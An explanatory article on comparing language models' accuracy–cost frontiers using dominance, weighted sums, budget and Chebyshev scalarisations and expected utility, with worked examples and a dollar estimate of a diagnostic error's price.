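# Scalarisation and expected utility for comparing accuracy–cost frontiers

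## Operating points, frontiers and why two of them can be hard to compare

An accuracy–cost frontier is the set of best trade-offs a system offers between getting answers right and keeping them cheap. The systems compared are mostly language models, which generate text and whose providers charge by the amount of text the models read and write. Scalarisation combines several objectives, such as accuracy and cost, into one number by a fixed rule. Expected utility is a theory from economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Researchers and buyers use both to compare two systems that each have a list of accuracy–cost pairs, since the pairs alone often do not show which system is better.

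### Settings and operating points

An operating point is one setting of a system, described by its average cost per query and its accuracy, the share of queries it answers correctly. For a company choosing among several models, each model is one operating point.

Many models now also have a reasoning-effort setting, which governs how much work the model does before it answers. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes a choice of low, medium or high, which the company presented as a way for customers to balance cost and capability. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort level is sent to the model as input along with the user's prompt. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same at every level, but training has taught it to be more or less thorough depending on that input. In one example, the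 same prompt produced about seven times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) at high effort.

Sweeping a setting means running the same questions at each of its values and recording the cost and accuracy each time. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, swept the effort levels of eight models on four benchmarks. On thirty problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna got 25.3% of its attempts right with reasoning off, then 75.7%, 85.3%, 94.7% and 96.7% at the four levels above. Cost usually rises with the effort level, but not always. On agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with software tools, GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, counting only tasks it solved at every level. It made 21.5 calls instead of 5.4, and the growing history of the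 work is billed again with each call.

The accuracy gained by spending more varies widely between models and tasks. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether models can identify a word's meaning in a sentence, GPT-5.5 gained 0.6 points between its lowest and highest effort, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained 7.3 points, from 77.0% to 84.3%. On the 85 visual questions of *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5's cost per question rose nearly a hundredfold between no reasoning and the highest effort, while its accuracy rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two correct answers to nine.

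A third kind of setting belongs to cascades, systems that try a cheap model first and pass doubtful queries to a dearer one. As Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, sets it out, the cheap model returns an answer with a confidence score, and the query moves on if the score falls below a deferral threshold. For two models the average cost per query is

average cost = c₁ + e · c₂

where c₁ is the average cost of the cheap model, e the share of queries that move on, and c₂ the average cost of the dearer model on those queries. The cheap model runs every time, so a query that moves on costs both amounts. Raising the threshold raises e, and with it the cost and usually the accuracy.

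Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tried 99 thresholds, from 0.01 to 0.99, on 2,100 decisions about whether a school pupil had shown understanding of a piece of mathematics. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the cheap model ($1.64 per thousand decisions) and Claude Opus 4.6 behind it ($9.49), a threshold of 0.77 sent 7% of the decisions to Opus. The formula gives a cost of about $2.30 per thousand, which matches the 76% saving Burleigh reports relative to using Opus throughout. The cascade's agreement with human markers, corrected for chance, was 0.802, against 0.819 for Opus alone. Different thresholds can give the same operating point. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values, so its cascade has at most four distinct operating points, however finely the threshold is varied.

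### Dominance and the frontier

One point dominates another if it is no worse on cost and accuracy and better on at least one. Among Burleigh's single models, Claude Haiku 4.5 ($1.64, 91.7% accuracy) dominates GPT-5.4 ($6.88, 91.0%), as does Gemini 3.1 Pro ($5.59, 92.5%). Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.6 ($9.49, 92.9%) dominates the other, because Opus is more accurate but costs more.

A system's Pareto frontier, or frontier for short, is the set of its operating points that none of its other points dominates. If the six models that Burleigh tested count as one system whose setting is the choice of model, five of them are on its frontier and GPT-5.4 is not. A user who cares only about cost and accuracy has no reason to pick GPT-5.4 here, however they weigh the two. The sample is finite, though, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would no longer dominate GPT-5.4 if GPT-5.4 gained about 1.5 points,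 or some thirty decisions out of 2,100.

There is a second way to read a frontier, which is often handier. For each budget, ask for the highest accuracy the system can reach without exceeding it on average. Bouchard defines the frontier of a cascade like this, as a function of the budget B:

best accuracy at budget B = the highest accuracy among settings whose average cost is at most B

For a system with a handful of settings, the frontier is a staircase. It stays flat between two points because a user who can't quite afford the next setting has to stay on the previous one. (Mixing, covered in the next section, fills in the steps by sending a random share of queries to each of two settings.) A frontier also looks better on the data used to select its settings than on new data. Bouchard let cascades use three, four or five models instead of two, which can't hurt performance on the queries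 used for tuning. On fresh queries, the longer cascades brought no gain in mean accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons.

Whether one operating point dominates another depends on how the evaluator measures cost and accuracy. Sun and colleagues tested a policy that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if the first answer fails a check. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, this policy solved more than always running GPT-5.6-luna at the highest effort, but it cost 8.2% more, so neither dominated. When they also charged for the user's waiting time, at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, the policy was 5.1% cheaper and did dominate. Changing how accuracy is measured can have a similar effect. On a set of 44 software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol solved 61.4% at low effort and 77.3% at its highest. Sun and colleagues then removed the project history, from which the model had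 been able to copy the official repair, and it solved 59.1% at both levels. The highest effort still cost more, at least on the tasks that the model solved at every level, so low effort now dominated it.

### Comparing two sets of points

Dominance can also be defined between whole sets of points. In *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities*, Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2023) say that a set covers every cost–accuracy pair that at least one of its points equals or dominates. One set dominates another if it covers everything the other covers and something more. The first condition holds when, for every point in the second set, some point in the first costs no more and is at least as accurate. *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes several grades of this relation, according to whether ties are allowed.

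Sun and colleagues provide real pairs to try it on. For 113 long software-engineering tasks, they calculated the success rate and average cost per task when a model makes one attempt and, if that fails, a second. The attempts can both run at low effort, both run at the highest effort tested, or run at low effort first and the highest second.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest |
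|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | $0.029, 2.8% | $0.308, 57.1% | $0.425, 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | $0.608, 34.7% | $1.692, 64.6% | $2.379, 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | $1.688, 59.6% | $3.796, 76.8% | $6.044, 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.806, 43.8% | $10.994, 59.0% | $17.607, 64.2% |

GPT-5.6-sol against Claude Sonnet 5 is an easy case. The middle point of GPT-5.6-sol, at $3.796 and 76.8%, is cheaper and more accurate than all three of Sonnet's points, so its set dominates. GPT-5.6-luna against GPT-5.6-terra is harder. Luna's dearest point dominates terra's two cheaper ones, and luna is the better buy at any budget below $2.379. Above that, terra solves 72.0% and luna never gets past 70.6%. The frontiers cross, and neither set dominates. Whether 1.4 points are worth nearly two dollars more per task is a question about the buyer. (A gap that small could easily be noise on 113 tasks, and if it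 disappeared luna would dominate outright.)

This is what Tu and colleagues mean when they call dominance between sets only a partial order. A total order, such as the order of numbers by size, ranks every pair of things, while a partial order leaves some pairs for the decision maker to rank. Two sets are incomparable exactly when each contains a point that no point of the other equals or dominates. *Multi-Objective Archiving* (2023) states the condition too broadly, calling two sets incomparable as soon as a point from one and a point from the other fail to dominate each other. GPT-5.6-sol's cheapest point and Sonnet's most expensive point do not dominate each other, but sol's set still dominates Sonnet's.

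### One number for a point, one number for a set

To rank crossing frontiers, people use functions that return a single number. A scalarisation scores one point from its cost and accuracy, and an indicator scores a whole set of points. The simplest way to build an indicator from a scalarisation is to score every point in the set and keep the best score. This corresponds to a user who has one fixed preference and is free to choose the setting, so the other points don't matter.

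Any indicator produces a total order because it gives each set a single number. When one set dominates the other, a sensible indicator adds little because it ranks the dominating set higher (a property called Pareto compliance, covered in the section on hypervolume and R2). When the sets cross, the indicator itself determines the order, and whoever chose it has decided, perhaps without noticing, how much accuracy is worth in cost. Even the choice of units can matter, since a rule that subtracts cost from accuracy can rank two sets differently in cents than in dollars unless its weights change with the units.

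Zitzler and colleagues proved that with two or more objectives, no finite list of numbers, each computed from one set at a time, can always show whether one set is better than another. The proof is by counting. On a downward-sloping line where no point dominates any other, every selection of points is a possible frontier, and there are more such selections than finite lists of real numbers. If frontiers have a limited number of points, one number is enough, but only if it stores the digits of every coordinate in one long decimal, and its size then doesn't indicate how good the set is. Numbers computed from pairs of sets can detect dominance correctly, but when frontiers cross they correctly show that neither dominates, so the buyer still has to choose. *A Pareto-metaheuristic for a bi-objective winner determination problem* (2012), a study of algorithms for choosing bids in an auction, used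 three indicators together to balance their weaknesses. That is prudent, but somebody still has to choose when the three disagree.

### Expected utility

Expected utility gives this choice a standard form. The expected utility of an act is the sum of P(o) · U(o) over its possible outcomes o, where P(o) is the probability of o if one chooses that act and U(o) is a number for how much the chooser values o. The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. For a language model answering a query, the outcomes are a right or a wrong answer at some cost, and accuracy gives the probability of a right one. The utilities have to come from the user, and a ranking of the outcomes is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose walking dry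 and unburdened is worth 10, dry with an umbrella 5, and wet 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 and leaving it gives 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. Averages make sense only on a scale where the gaps between values are meaningful, which is why defenders of the theory usually allow utilities to change only by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one. Judging a choice only by average accuracy and average cost likewise assumes that every right answer is worth the same and that every extra cent matters equally.

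### Systems A and B

Two invented systems will serve from here on. Each has three settings, written as (cents per query, accuracy):

- System A: (1, 0.60), (2, 0.74), (4, 0.80)
- System B: (1, 0.50), (4, 0.62), (10, 0.92)

All three points of each system are on that system's frontier, because each more expensive point is also more accurate. If every query uses the same setting, the best accuracy at each budget is as follows.

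| Budget per query | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to under 2 cents | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 to under 4 cents | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 4 to under 10 cents | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 cents or more | 0.80 | 0.92 |

System A is at least as accurate as System B at every budget below 10 cents, and B is more accurate from 10 cents upward. A's (1, 0.60) dominates B's (1, 0.50), and A's (2, 0.74) dominates B's (4, 0.62). But A does not dominate B, because no point in A reaches B's accuracy of 0.92. B does not dominate A either, because its only point with an accuracy above 0.62 costs 10 cents. Someone with 3 cents to spend per query should choose A, while someone who needs 90% accuracy has to choose B and spend 10 cents.

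Each later section applies one comparison method to these six points. Some methods rank A higher and others rank B higher, depending on their assumptions about the user.

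## The weighted sum: comparing frontiers at one fixed price

A user who knows what a wrong answer costs them can compare two systems with very little arithmetic. They multiply the accuracy of an operating point by a price and subtract its cost:

U = v × accuracy − cost

Here v is the price of error, the most the user would pay to avoid one wrong answer, and U is the operating point's utility in money per query. Optimisation researchers call this kind of rule a weighted sum or a linear scalarisation. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper about a chat interface for optimisation problems, traces it to the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh in 1963.

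The weighted sum v × a − c is an expected utility. Suppose a right answer is worth v, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the user pays c either way. A setting with accuracy a then gives v − c with probability a and −c with probability 1 − a, so its expected utility is a(v − c) − (1 − a)c = v × a − c. Minimising cost plus the expected loss from errors, c + v × (1 − a), picks the same setting, because the two quantities always sum to v.

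The price v is an exchange rate, measured here in cents per error avoided. At v = 50 cents, one percentage point of accuracy is worth half a cent per query, whatever the accuracy and cost already are. Points with equal utility therefore lie on a straight line with slope 1/v when accuracy is plotted vertically against cost. The line rises two percentage points for each extra cent at v = 50, and ten at v = 10. The user prefers the system's point on the highest such line, and the utility of that point is the system's score.

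### Systems A and B at four prices

System A's points, written as (cost in cents, accuracy), are (1, 0.60), (2, 0.74) and (4, 0.80). Moving from the first to the second costs 1 cent more and adds 14 percentage points of accuracy, which pays off if 0.14v is more than 1, or v is above 7.1 cents. Moving from the second to the third costs 2 cents more, adds 6 percentage points and pays off if v is above 33.3 cents. System B's points are (1, 0.50), (4, 0.62) and (10, 0.92). Its best point changes directly from the first to the third at v = 21.4 cents, where the extra 42 percentage points are worth the extra 9 cents.

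| Price of error | A's best point | A's utility | B's best point | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | (2, 0.74) | 5.4 | (1, 0.50) | 4 |
| 50 cents | (4, 0.80) | 36 | (10, 0.92) | 36 |
| 100 cents | (4, 0.80) | 76 | (10, 0.92) | 82 |
| 500 cents | (4, 0.80) | 396 | (10, 0.92) | 450 |

The systems tie at 50 cents, because B's best point then costs 6 cents more than A's and is 12 points more accurate, and 6 / 0.12 = 50. A is ahead at every lower price above zero, and B is ahead at every higher price. The utilities are in cents, so the gap between them is how much more one system is worth per query. At v = 100, B is worth 6 cents more than A, so a user should still prefer B if its provider added a surcharge of 5 cents per query.

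The same calculation settles the comparison between GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-luna that dominance left open. On Sun and colleagues' software-engineering tasks, terra's dearest option solved 1.4 points more than luna's and cost $1.954 more per task, so it is the better buy only for someone who values a solved task at more than $1.954 / 0.014, or about $140. A buyer doesn't need an exact price to use a result like this, just a view on which side of $140 they are on. (How to estimate v properly is the subject of the next section.)

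### Weights that hide a price

Many papers write the weighted sum with weights that add up to one, as w × accuracy − (1 − w) × cost. Dividing by 1 − w shows that this is the same rule with v = w / (1 − w), measured in the unit of cost. Equal weights therefore set the price of error at one cent if the evaluator records costs in cents and at one dollar if in dollars, so they are not a neutral choice.

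Suppose an evaluator tries nine weights to be safe, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. With costs in cents, these weights correspond to prices from 0.11 to 9 cents, and A wins at all nine. With costs in dollars, the prices run from 11 cents to 9 dollars, and A wins at the first three weights and B at the other six.

A common remedy is to rescale the objectives before weighting them. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026), a study of the computer-aided design of structures, divides each objective by the value it takes when the other objective is at its best. This removes the units, but the price now depends on which systems are in the comparison. If we rescale only the cost of A and B in this way, we divide by 10 cents, the cost of the most accurate setting. Equal weights then mean v = 10 cents, and A wins. Now add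 a third system with a single setting that costs a dollar and gets 93% right. The divisor becomes 100 cents, equal weights mean v = 100 cents, and B beats A. The ranking of A and B has reversed because we added a system that scores −7 at the new price and so isn't worth buying. It seems much better to state v in money from the start.

### Points that no price selects

B's middle point, (4, 0.62), is on B's frontier but is not the best choice at any price v. It beats the cheapest point only if 12 points of accuracy are worth more than 3 cents, which requires v above 25. But it beats the most expensive point only if 30 points are worth less than 6 cents, which requires v below 20. On the plot, the middle point is two accuracy points below the straight line from (1, 0.50) to (10, 0.92), which passes through 0.64 at 4 cents.

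A frontier point is supported if it is the best choice for at least one weighted sum, and unsupported otherwise. All three of A's points are supported, but only two of B's are. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) warns that several conflicting definitions are in use. If B's middle point had an accuracy of 0.64, it would lie exactly on the straight edge between the two outer points. It would then tie with both of them at 21.4 cents and lose to one of them at every other price. *Folklore* would count it as supported but not as extreme-supported, a term that applies only to corner points.

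De Weer and colleagues explain that if both weights are positive, whatever maximises the weighted sum is on the frontier, so a user who trusts their price never ends up with a dominated point. But some frontier points may maximise no weighted sum unless the frontier, together with everything it dominates, forms a convex shape, meaning one without dents. Frontiers have this shape when each extra cent buys less accuracy than the one before. Sun and colleagues' four models follow that pattern on the software-engineering tasks, where all twelve points are supported within their own model's set. A system like B, which is inaccurate until the user spends a lot, will have a dent. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the extreme case of a frontier that bends inward along its whole length, on which weighted sums find only the two endpoints.

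With few test questions, it can be hard to tell whether a dent is real. An accuracy of 62% measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is more than the depth of B's dent.

### Mixing two settings

System B can beat its own middle point by mixing its other two settings. If it sends a random two queries in seven to the 10-cent setting and the rest to the 1-cent setting, the average cost is (5 × 1 + 2 × 10) / 7 = 3.57 cents and the accuracy is (5 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.92) / 7 = 0.62. This matches the middle point's accuracy for 0.43 cents less. If it sends one query in three to the 10-cent setting, the average cost is 4 cents, the same as the middle point, and the accuracy is 0.64.

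Mixing two settings in different shares reaches every point on the straight line between them. The upper boundary of the points mixing can reach is the convex hull, and its corners are the extreme-supported points. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) give the general argument for neural networks in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. If a system runs one network with probability t and another with probability 1 − t, its expected loss is the average of their losses, weighted by those probabilities. Mixing therefore fills in the dents in the frontier, so each point on the resulting frontier is optimal for some weighted sum.

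Mixing never changes a system's weighted-sum score, because the utility of a mix is the average of the utilities of its parts and cannot exceed that of the better part. Mixing does change a comparison by budget. Without it, B overtakes A at a budget of 10 cents. With it, B reaches A's top accuracy of 0.80 at an average of 7.43 cents per query, by sending five queries in seven to its more expensive setting, and is ahead at any higher budget.

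A buyer who can split queries between the two systems does better still. At an average budget of 7 cents, A alone gets 0.80 and B alone, with mixing, gets 0.78. Sending half the queries to A's 4-cent setting and half to B's 10-cent setting gets 0.86. The combined hull has a straight edge between those two settings, and the slope of that edge corresponds to the 50-cent price at which A and B tie.

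Mixing is legitimate for someone who has many queries and cares about the total bill and the total number of right answers. If all queries at the same setting cost the same, 1,000 queries in the two-in-seven mix cost $35.71 on average, with a standard deviation of about $1.29. An operator can remove that variation by sending exactly 286 queries to the expensive setting instead of assigning them at random.

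Mixing two settings doesn't help with a one-off decision. Someone with a single question pays either 1 cent for a 50% chance of a right answer or 10 cents for a 92% chance. Before the draw, their chance is 62%, the same as with the middle point, but they never pay the average price of 3.57 cents. A draw between two settings cannot have higher expected utility than the better of the two, so the reason to mix is a limit on average spending. If no query may cost more than 4 cents, the mix is ruled out because it exceeds the cap two times in seven, and the middle point is the best B can offer.

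### Searching for a frontier with weights

If v really is the user's price, the points that a weighted sum misses are points the user doesn't want. Missing them matters when someone tries to find the frontier by optimising weighted sums with one set of weights after another. Engineers often work like this because each design takes a long computation. Das and Dennis (1997) identified two problems with the practice in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*.

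One is the missing region, for which they gave a geometrical argument. In the accuracy–cost plot, maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line up and to the left until it is about to leave the reachable points. If the frontier bulges outward everywhere, each of its points is the last contact for some slope. Where the frontier has a dent, a line of any slope passes the bottom of the dent while it still touches reachable points on at least one side.

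The other problem is that evenly spaced weights generally do not give evenly spaced points, even on a frontier without dents, because the weights fix the slope at the chosen point, not its position. On an invented smooth frontier, for example, accuracy is 1 − 0.5/cost, with cost in cents and starting at 1. At a price of v cents, maximising v × accuracy − cost gives a best cost of √(v/2). Ten evenly spaced prices from 20 to 200 cents then give costs of 3.2, 4.5, 5.5, 6.3, 7.1, 7.7, 8.4, 8.9, 9.5 and 10 cents. None falls below 3.2 cents, where accuracy climbs fastest. Getting costs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 cents takes prices of 2, 8, 18 and so on up to 200 cents, with gaps that grow from 6 to 38 cents. Botros, Wilde and colleagues, who work on robotics, avoid even spacing for this reason. They compute a finite set of weights whose solutions come close to the solution for any other weights.

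Combining frontiers that have no dents can also create dents. De Weer and colleagues show this by optimising three layouts of a small truss (a framework of bars) for low volume and high stiffness. Each layout's problem is convex and they can solve it exactly, but the best layout changes along the combined frontier, which jumps at volumes of about 0.07 and 0.055. Similarly, a buyer choosing among several models has a frontier that is the upper edge of the models' separate frontiers, so it can have a dent wherever two of them cross.

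In the early 2020s, machine-learning researchers argued over the missing region in multi-task learning, where the trade-off is between tasks. One network learns several tasks, usually by minimising a weighted sum of their losses. Hu and colleagues analysed linear networks whose shared layer is too narrow to fit all the tasks. They proved that for the narrowest such layer, and for one just short of wide enough, the achievable losses form a union of 2^(k−1) surfaces for k tasks. Balanced solutions can lie in the valleys where the surfaces meet, and no weighted sum can reach those solutions. Hu and colleagues also trained 100,000 models, with random weights on the losses, to predict the torques in three joints of a robot arm. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the frontier, where the model does well on one or two tasks, and left a large part of the centre empty. Two algorithms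 designed for several objectives found solutions in the centre.

But Hu and colleagues acknowledged that well-tuned weighted sums had matched or beaten the specialised algorithms in earlier experiments, and said that theory had yet to explain this. *AutoScale* (2025) cited several large experiments with the same result and treated the computation needed to find good weights as the main open problem. Comparing finished systems is much easier than training one, because the evaluator already has the list of operating points and can find the frontier by checking dominance, without any weights.

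### Budgets and Chebyshev scores

Some users' preferences don't fit a weighted sum, and other scalarisations can select the points it misses. The simplest is the budget rule from the previous section, which picks the highest accuracy within a given cost and is known in optimisation as the ε-constraint method. De Weer and colleagues state the theorem that every frontier point is the answer for some budget, namely its own cost, even if the frontier has dents. With a budget of 4 cents per query and no mixing, the rule selects B's middle point.

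One can instead set a minimum accuracy and minimise cost. To reach 60%, A needs 1 cent and B needs 4, again at its middle point. Both versions are in use for language-model systems. *Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent methods, SCOPE, which minimises cost above a quality threshold, and VineLM, which maximises accuracy within a cost or time budget.

A budget also has odd implications, because it treats every cent below the limit as free and the first cent above it as unaffordable. The user picks A at a limit of 9.9 cents and B at 10, so a tenth of a cent changes the ranking. Some budgets are too small for any option (half a cent, in this example), and raising the limit beyond 10 cents changes nothing.

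The other standard method is the Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff). It starts from an ideal point with cost c* and accuracy a*, and scores each operating point by its worst weighted shortfall from the ideal:

shortfall = the larger of v × (a* − accuracy) and cost − c*

The best point is the one with the smallest shortfall from the ideal, which here is a free system that is always right (c* = 0, a* = 1). At v = 12, B's three points have shortfalls of 6, 4.56 and 10, so the middle one is best. It stays the best of the three for every v between 8 and 26.3.

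The Chebyshev method works for any shape of frontier. Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, cite the theorem that every Pareto-optimal solution is the Chebyshev choice for some weights. The method can also return a point that another point ties on one objective and beats on the other, so the user should break ties by checking dominance. De Weer and colleagues favour a related method by Pascoletti and Serafini, which takes a starting point a and a direction r and finds the smallest t such that every objective is within a + t × r. For positive r, this is the same as minimising a Chebyshev score, the largest of (objective − a) / r. In their structural examples it handled jumps and dents, while weighted sums and budget constraints could leave clusters and gaps. Unlike the budget method, it always has an answer.

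Chebyshev scores can also single out a mix. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), on reinforcement learning with several rewards, notes that when random mixes are available, one set of weights in a weighted sum cannot distinguish between points on a straight edge. At a price of 21.4 cents, every mix of B's outer settings has the same utility, 9.7 cents, but varying the Chebyshev weights picks out each mix.

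In a Chebyshev score, though, v is no longer the price of an error, and I doubt many buyers would recognise their preferences in the score. At v = 60, B's most expensive point has a shortfall of 10, all of it from cost, so raising its accuracy from 0.92 to 1.00 would not improve its score. The ranking of A and B also depends on the ideal point. If the ideal is free and perfect, they tie at v = 50, which happens to be where they tie under the weighted sum. If the ideal instead combines the best cost and the best accuracy that either system offers, 1 cent and 0.92, they tie at v = 75. At v = 60, B therefore scores better under the first ideal and A under the second.

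Chebyshev scores are more useful for searching for new operating points than for choosing among existing ones, and even in search the gain depends on the frontier. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses them to evolve agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and lets it use tools. On a benchmark of secure code, the frontier held only two harnesses in the early generations, and in the last generation a single harness was best on both objectives. Reaching into dents matters little on such a frontier, although the scores still helped reject changes that improved one objective by sacrificing the other. Training a network on a Chebyshev score is also difficult, because taking the larger of two numbers creates kinks that gradient methods handle badly. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) therefore replaces the maximum with a smooth function. Choosing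 from a finished list of operating points involves no gradients, so the ordinary version is enough.

### How much weighted sums miss in practice

*A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that in optimisation problems with whole-number choices, most frontier points may be unsupported. Assigning language models to roles in a workflow is such a problem, and in October 2026 Xie and colleagues measured what weighted sums can reach there. In their workflow for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require looking things up, one model plans and another searches and answers. Ten candidate models gave 100 settings, or ways to assign a model to each role, and the researchers ran all of them on the same 200 questions for $62.58. They did the same for a set of mathematics problems and took six more benchmarks from SCOPE's published records, with between 23 and 1,681 settings each.

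For each of the eight benchmarks, they found the frontier and its supported points, which are the points that maximise quality − λ × cost for some λ ≥ 0. This is the weighted sum with v = 1/λ. On every benchmark, the supported points alone kept more than 99.9% of the frontier's hypervolume, the area it dominates on a rescaled plot. On two benchmarks every frontier point was supported. On HotpotQA only 6 of the 15 were, but dropping the other nine reduced the hypervolume by only 0.00066 out of a possible 1.

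Most of HotpotQA's frontier lies in dents, but the dents are shallow. They may be deeper on other frontiers, especially those of systems with few settings. With the same kind of reference point, removing System B's middle point would reduce its hypervolume by about 13%.

A small loss of area can also hide a real loss for a particular user. The omitted HotpotQA point furthest from the remaining points is 0.0716 away, on a plot that divides cost by slightly more than the cost of the most expensive setting. That gap could be as much as 7 points of quality or 7.5% of the most expensive setting's cost. For a user whose preferred setting costs 1% as much as the most expensive one, that cost increase would mean paying more than eight times as much.

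Xie and colleagues' search method uses weighted sums but can also find frontier points that no weighted sum would select. It chooses which setting to test next by something close to quality − λ × cost, and lowers λ step by step so that it also tests more expensive settings. It then bases its recommendations on a dominance check across estimates for all the settings, not only those that some λ selected. After spending 30% of the cost of a full evaluation, it had found on average 74% of HotpotQA's frontier points, although only 40% of the frontier points are supported.

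## Putting a dollar price on errors to choose a language model

A buyer needs a price of error to use the weighted sum. Zellinger's Caltech doctoral thesis, *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (2026), shows how a buyer could estimate that price and use it to choose a language model. The relevant chapter began as a July 2025 paper with Matt Thomson.

### The reward for each query

Each query earns a reward in dollars, and a system's score is its average reward:

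reward = −(cost + λ_L × latency + λ_E × error + λ_A × abstention)

Cost is the amount charged for the query, and latency is how long the answer takes. Error is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Abstention is 1 if the system declines to answer, perhaps to hand the query to a person. The three λs are the prices of a second's delay, an error and an abstention. A cascade's cost and latency add up over every model it tries, while a router's come from the one model it picks, plus a small overhead. The formula can include other objectives, such as privacy, if the buyer can price them.

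The reward counts only losses, so it is never positive. If delay costs nothing and the system always answers, the average reward is the weighted sum minus v, with v = λ_E. Systems A and B therefore still tie when the price of an error is 50 cents.

Charging for latency can move that tie considerably. Suppose B's 10-cent setting takes 30 seconds longer than A's 4-cent setting, and the buyer charges for delay at Sun and colleagues' rate of $33.54 an hour. The wait adds 28 cents to the 6-cent difference between the settings, so B's extra 12 points of accuracy must now offset 34 cents, and the two systems tie at a price of error of $2.83.

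Zellinger defines the prices by indifference, which in economics means having no preference between two options. The price of error is the amount an organisation would pay to avoid one error, and also the amount of cash that would make up for suffering one. These amounts are close when they are small but can differ greatly when they are large. A clinic with $1 million can't pay $10 million to avoid an error, though it might want that much to accept one. The formula also counts ten errors at $100 as equal to one at $1,000, and a risk-averse organisation would disagree. Like any use of average accuracy, it doesn't account for whether a model's few mistakes fall on the queries that matter most.

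A buyer who is unsure of the prices can check which system wins over a range of them. Often the winner hardly changes. The alternative is to treat the prices as random and average over them:

score = the average over λ of R(λ), where R(λ) is the best average reward that any setting of the system reaches at prices λ

The example in the thesis is a law that may change malpractice payouts. Because each R(λ) uses the best setting for those prices, the formula assumes that the user learns the prices before choosing a setting. Suppose the price of error is equally likely to be 10 or 80 cents. On the weighted-sum scale, A scores 5.4 at the low price and 60 at the high one, an average of 32.7. B scores 4 and 63.6, an average of 33.8, so B is better. If the user must choose a setting before learning the price, only the average price of 45 cents matters, because the reward is linear in the price. A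 then scores 32 and B scores 31.4, so A is better.

### Estimating the price of a wrong diagnosis

The worked example in the thesis is medical diagnosis. It counts the cost of lawsuits, so the price of an error is the average payout multiplied by the chance that an error leads to a suit:

λ_E = average payout × P(suit | error), where P(suit | error) = P(error | suit) × P(suit) / P(error)

The second equation is Bayes' theorem, which turns the share of suits that involve a real error into the share of errors that lead to a suit. The inputs come from studies of American medicine.

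- The average payout was $485,348, which the calculation rounds to $500,000.
- About two thirds of suits arose from a genuine error.
- A doctor has a 7.4% chance of facing a claim in a given year, or one claim every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, that is one claim per 100,000 diagnoses or so.
- About one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year. Since people get several diagnoses a year, the calculation takes the error rate per diagnosis to be 1 in 100.

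The chance that an error leads to a suit is then (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or 1 in 1,500, and $500,000 / 1,500 is $333. But Zellinger introduces the calculation with an estimate of about $1,000, and later gives a range of $100 to $1,000. The same formula gives $1,000 only if one diagnosis in 300 is wrong, rather than one in 100.

The error rate is probably the least certain input. Errors affecting one adult in 20 per year amount to one error per 100 diagnoses only if the average adult gets about five diagnoses a year. With two a year, the rate would be 1 in 40 and the price $133. The calculation also applies the average payout to every suit, which makes the price too high if some suits end without payment.

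A bigger problem is that the thesis's estimate treats 1,499 of every 1,500 errors as free. A hospital's insurer may see them that way, but errors also harm patients. A health service that valued the average harm to a patient at $1,000 per error would get a price of $1,333, and the thesis's estimate leaves out most of that.

This imprecision often doesn't matter when choosing a model. One percentage point of accuracy is worth $1.33 per query at a price of $133 per error, and $10 at a price of $1,000. The models in the thesis cost less than ten cents per query, so the more accurate one is the better choice at either price.

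The price matters more for deciding when to abstain. If a person can take over a query for $5, an error costs $333 and the model's own cost is negligible, the system should hand over every query on which its chance of being wrong exceeds 5/333, or 1.5%. At $1,000 the cutoff falls to 0.5%. A later chapter of the thesis gives some idea of what abstention can achieve. On difficult mathematics questions, Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, had an error rate of about 3%. Passing the 7.5% of questions with the longest chains of reasoning to a human expert cut that to under 1%. Two points fewer errors for 7.5 points more abstentions is a good trade if an abstention costs less than about 27% of an error. (The experiment treats the expert as instant and infallible.)

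### Reasoning models against cheaper ones

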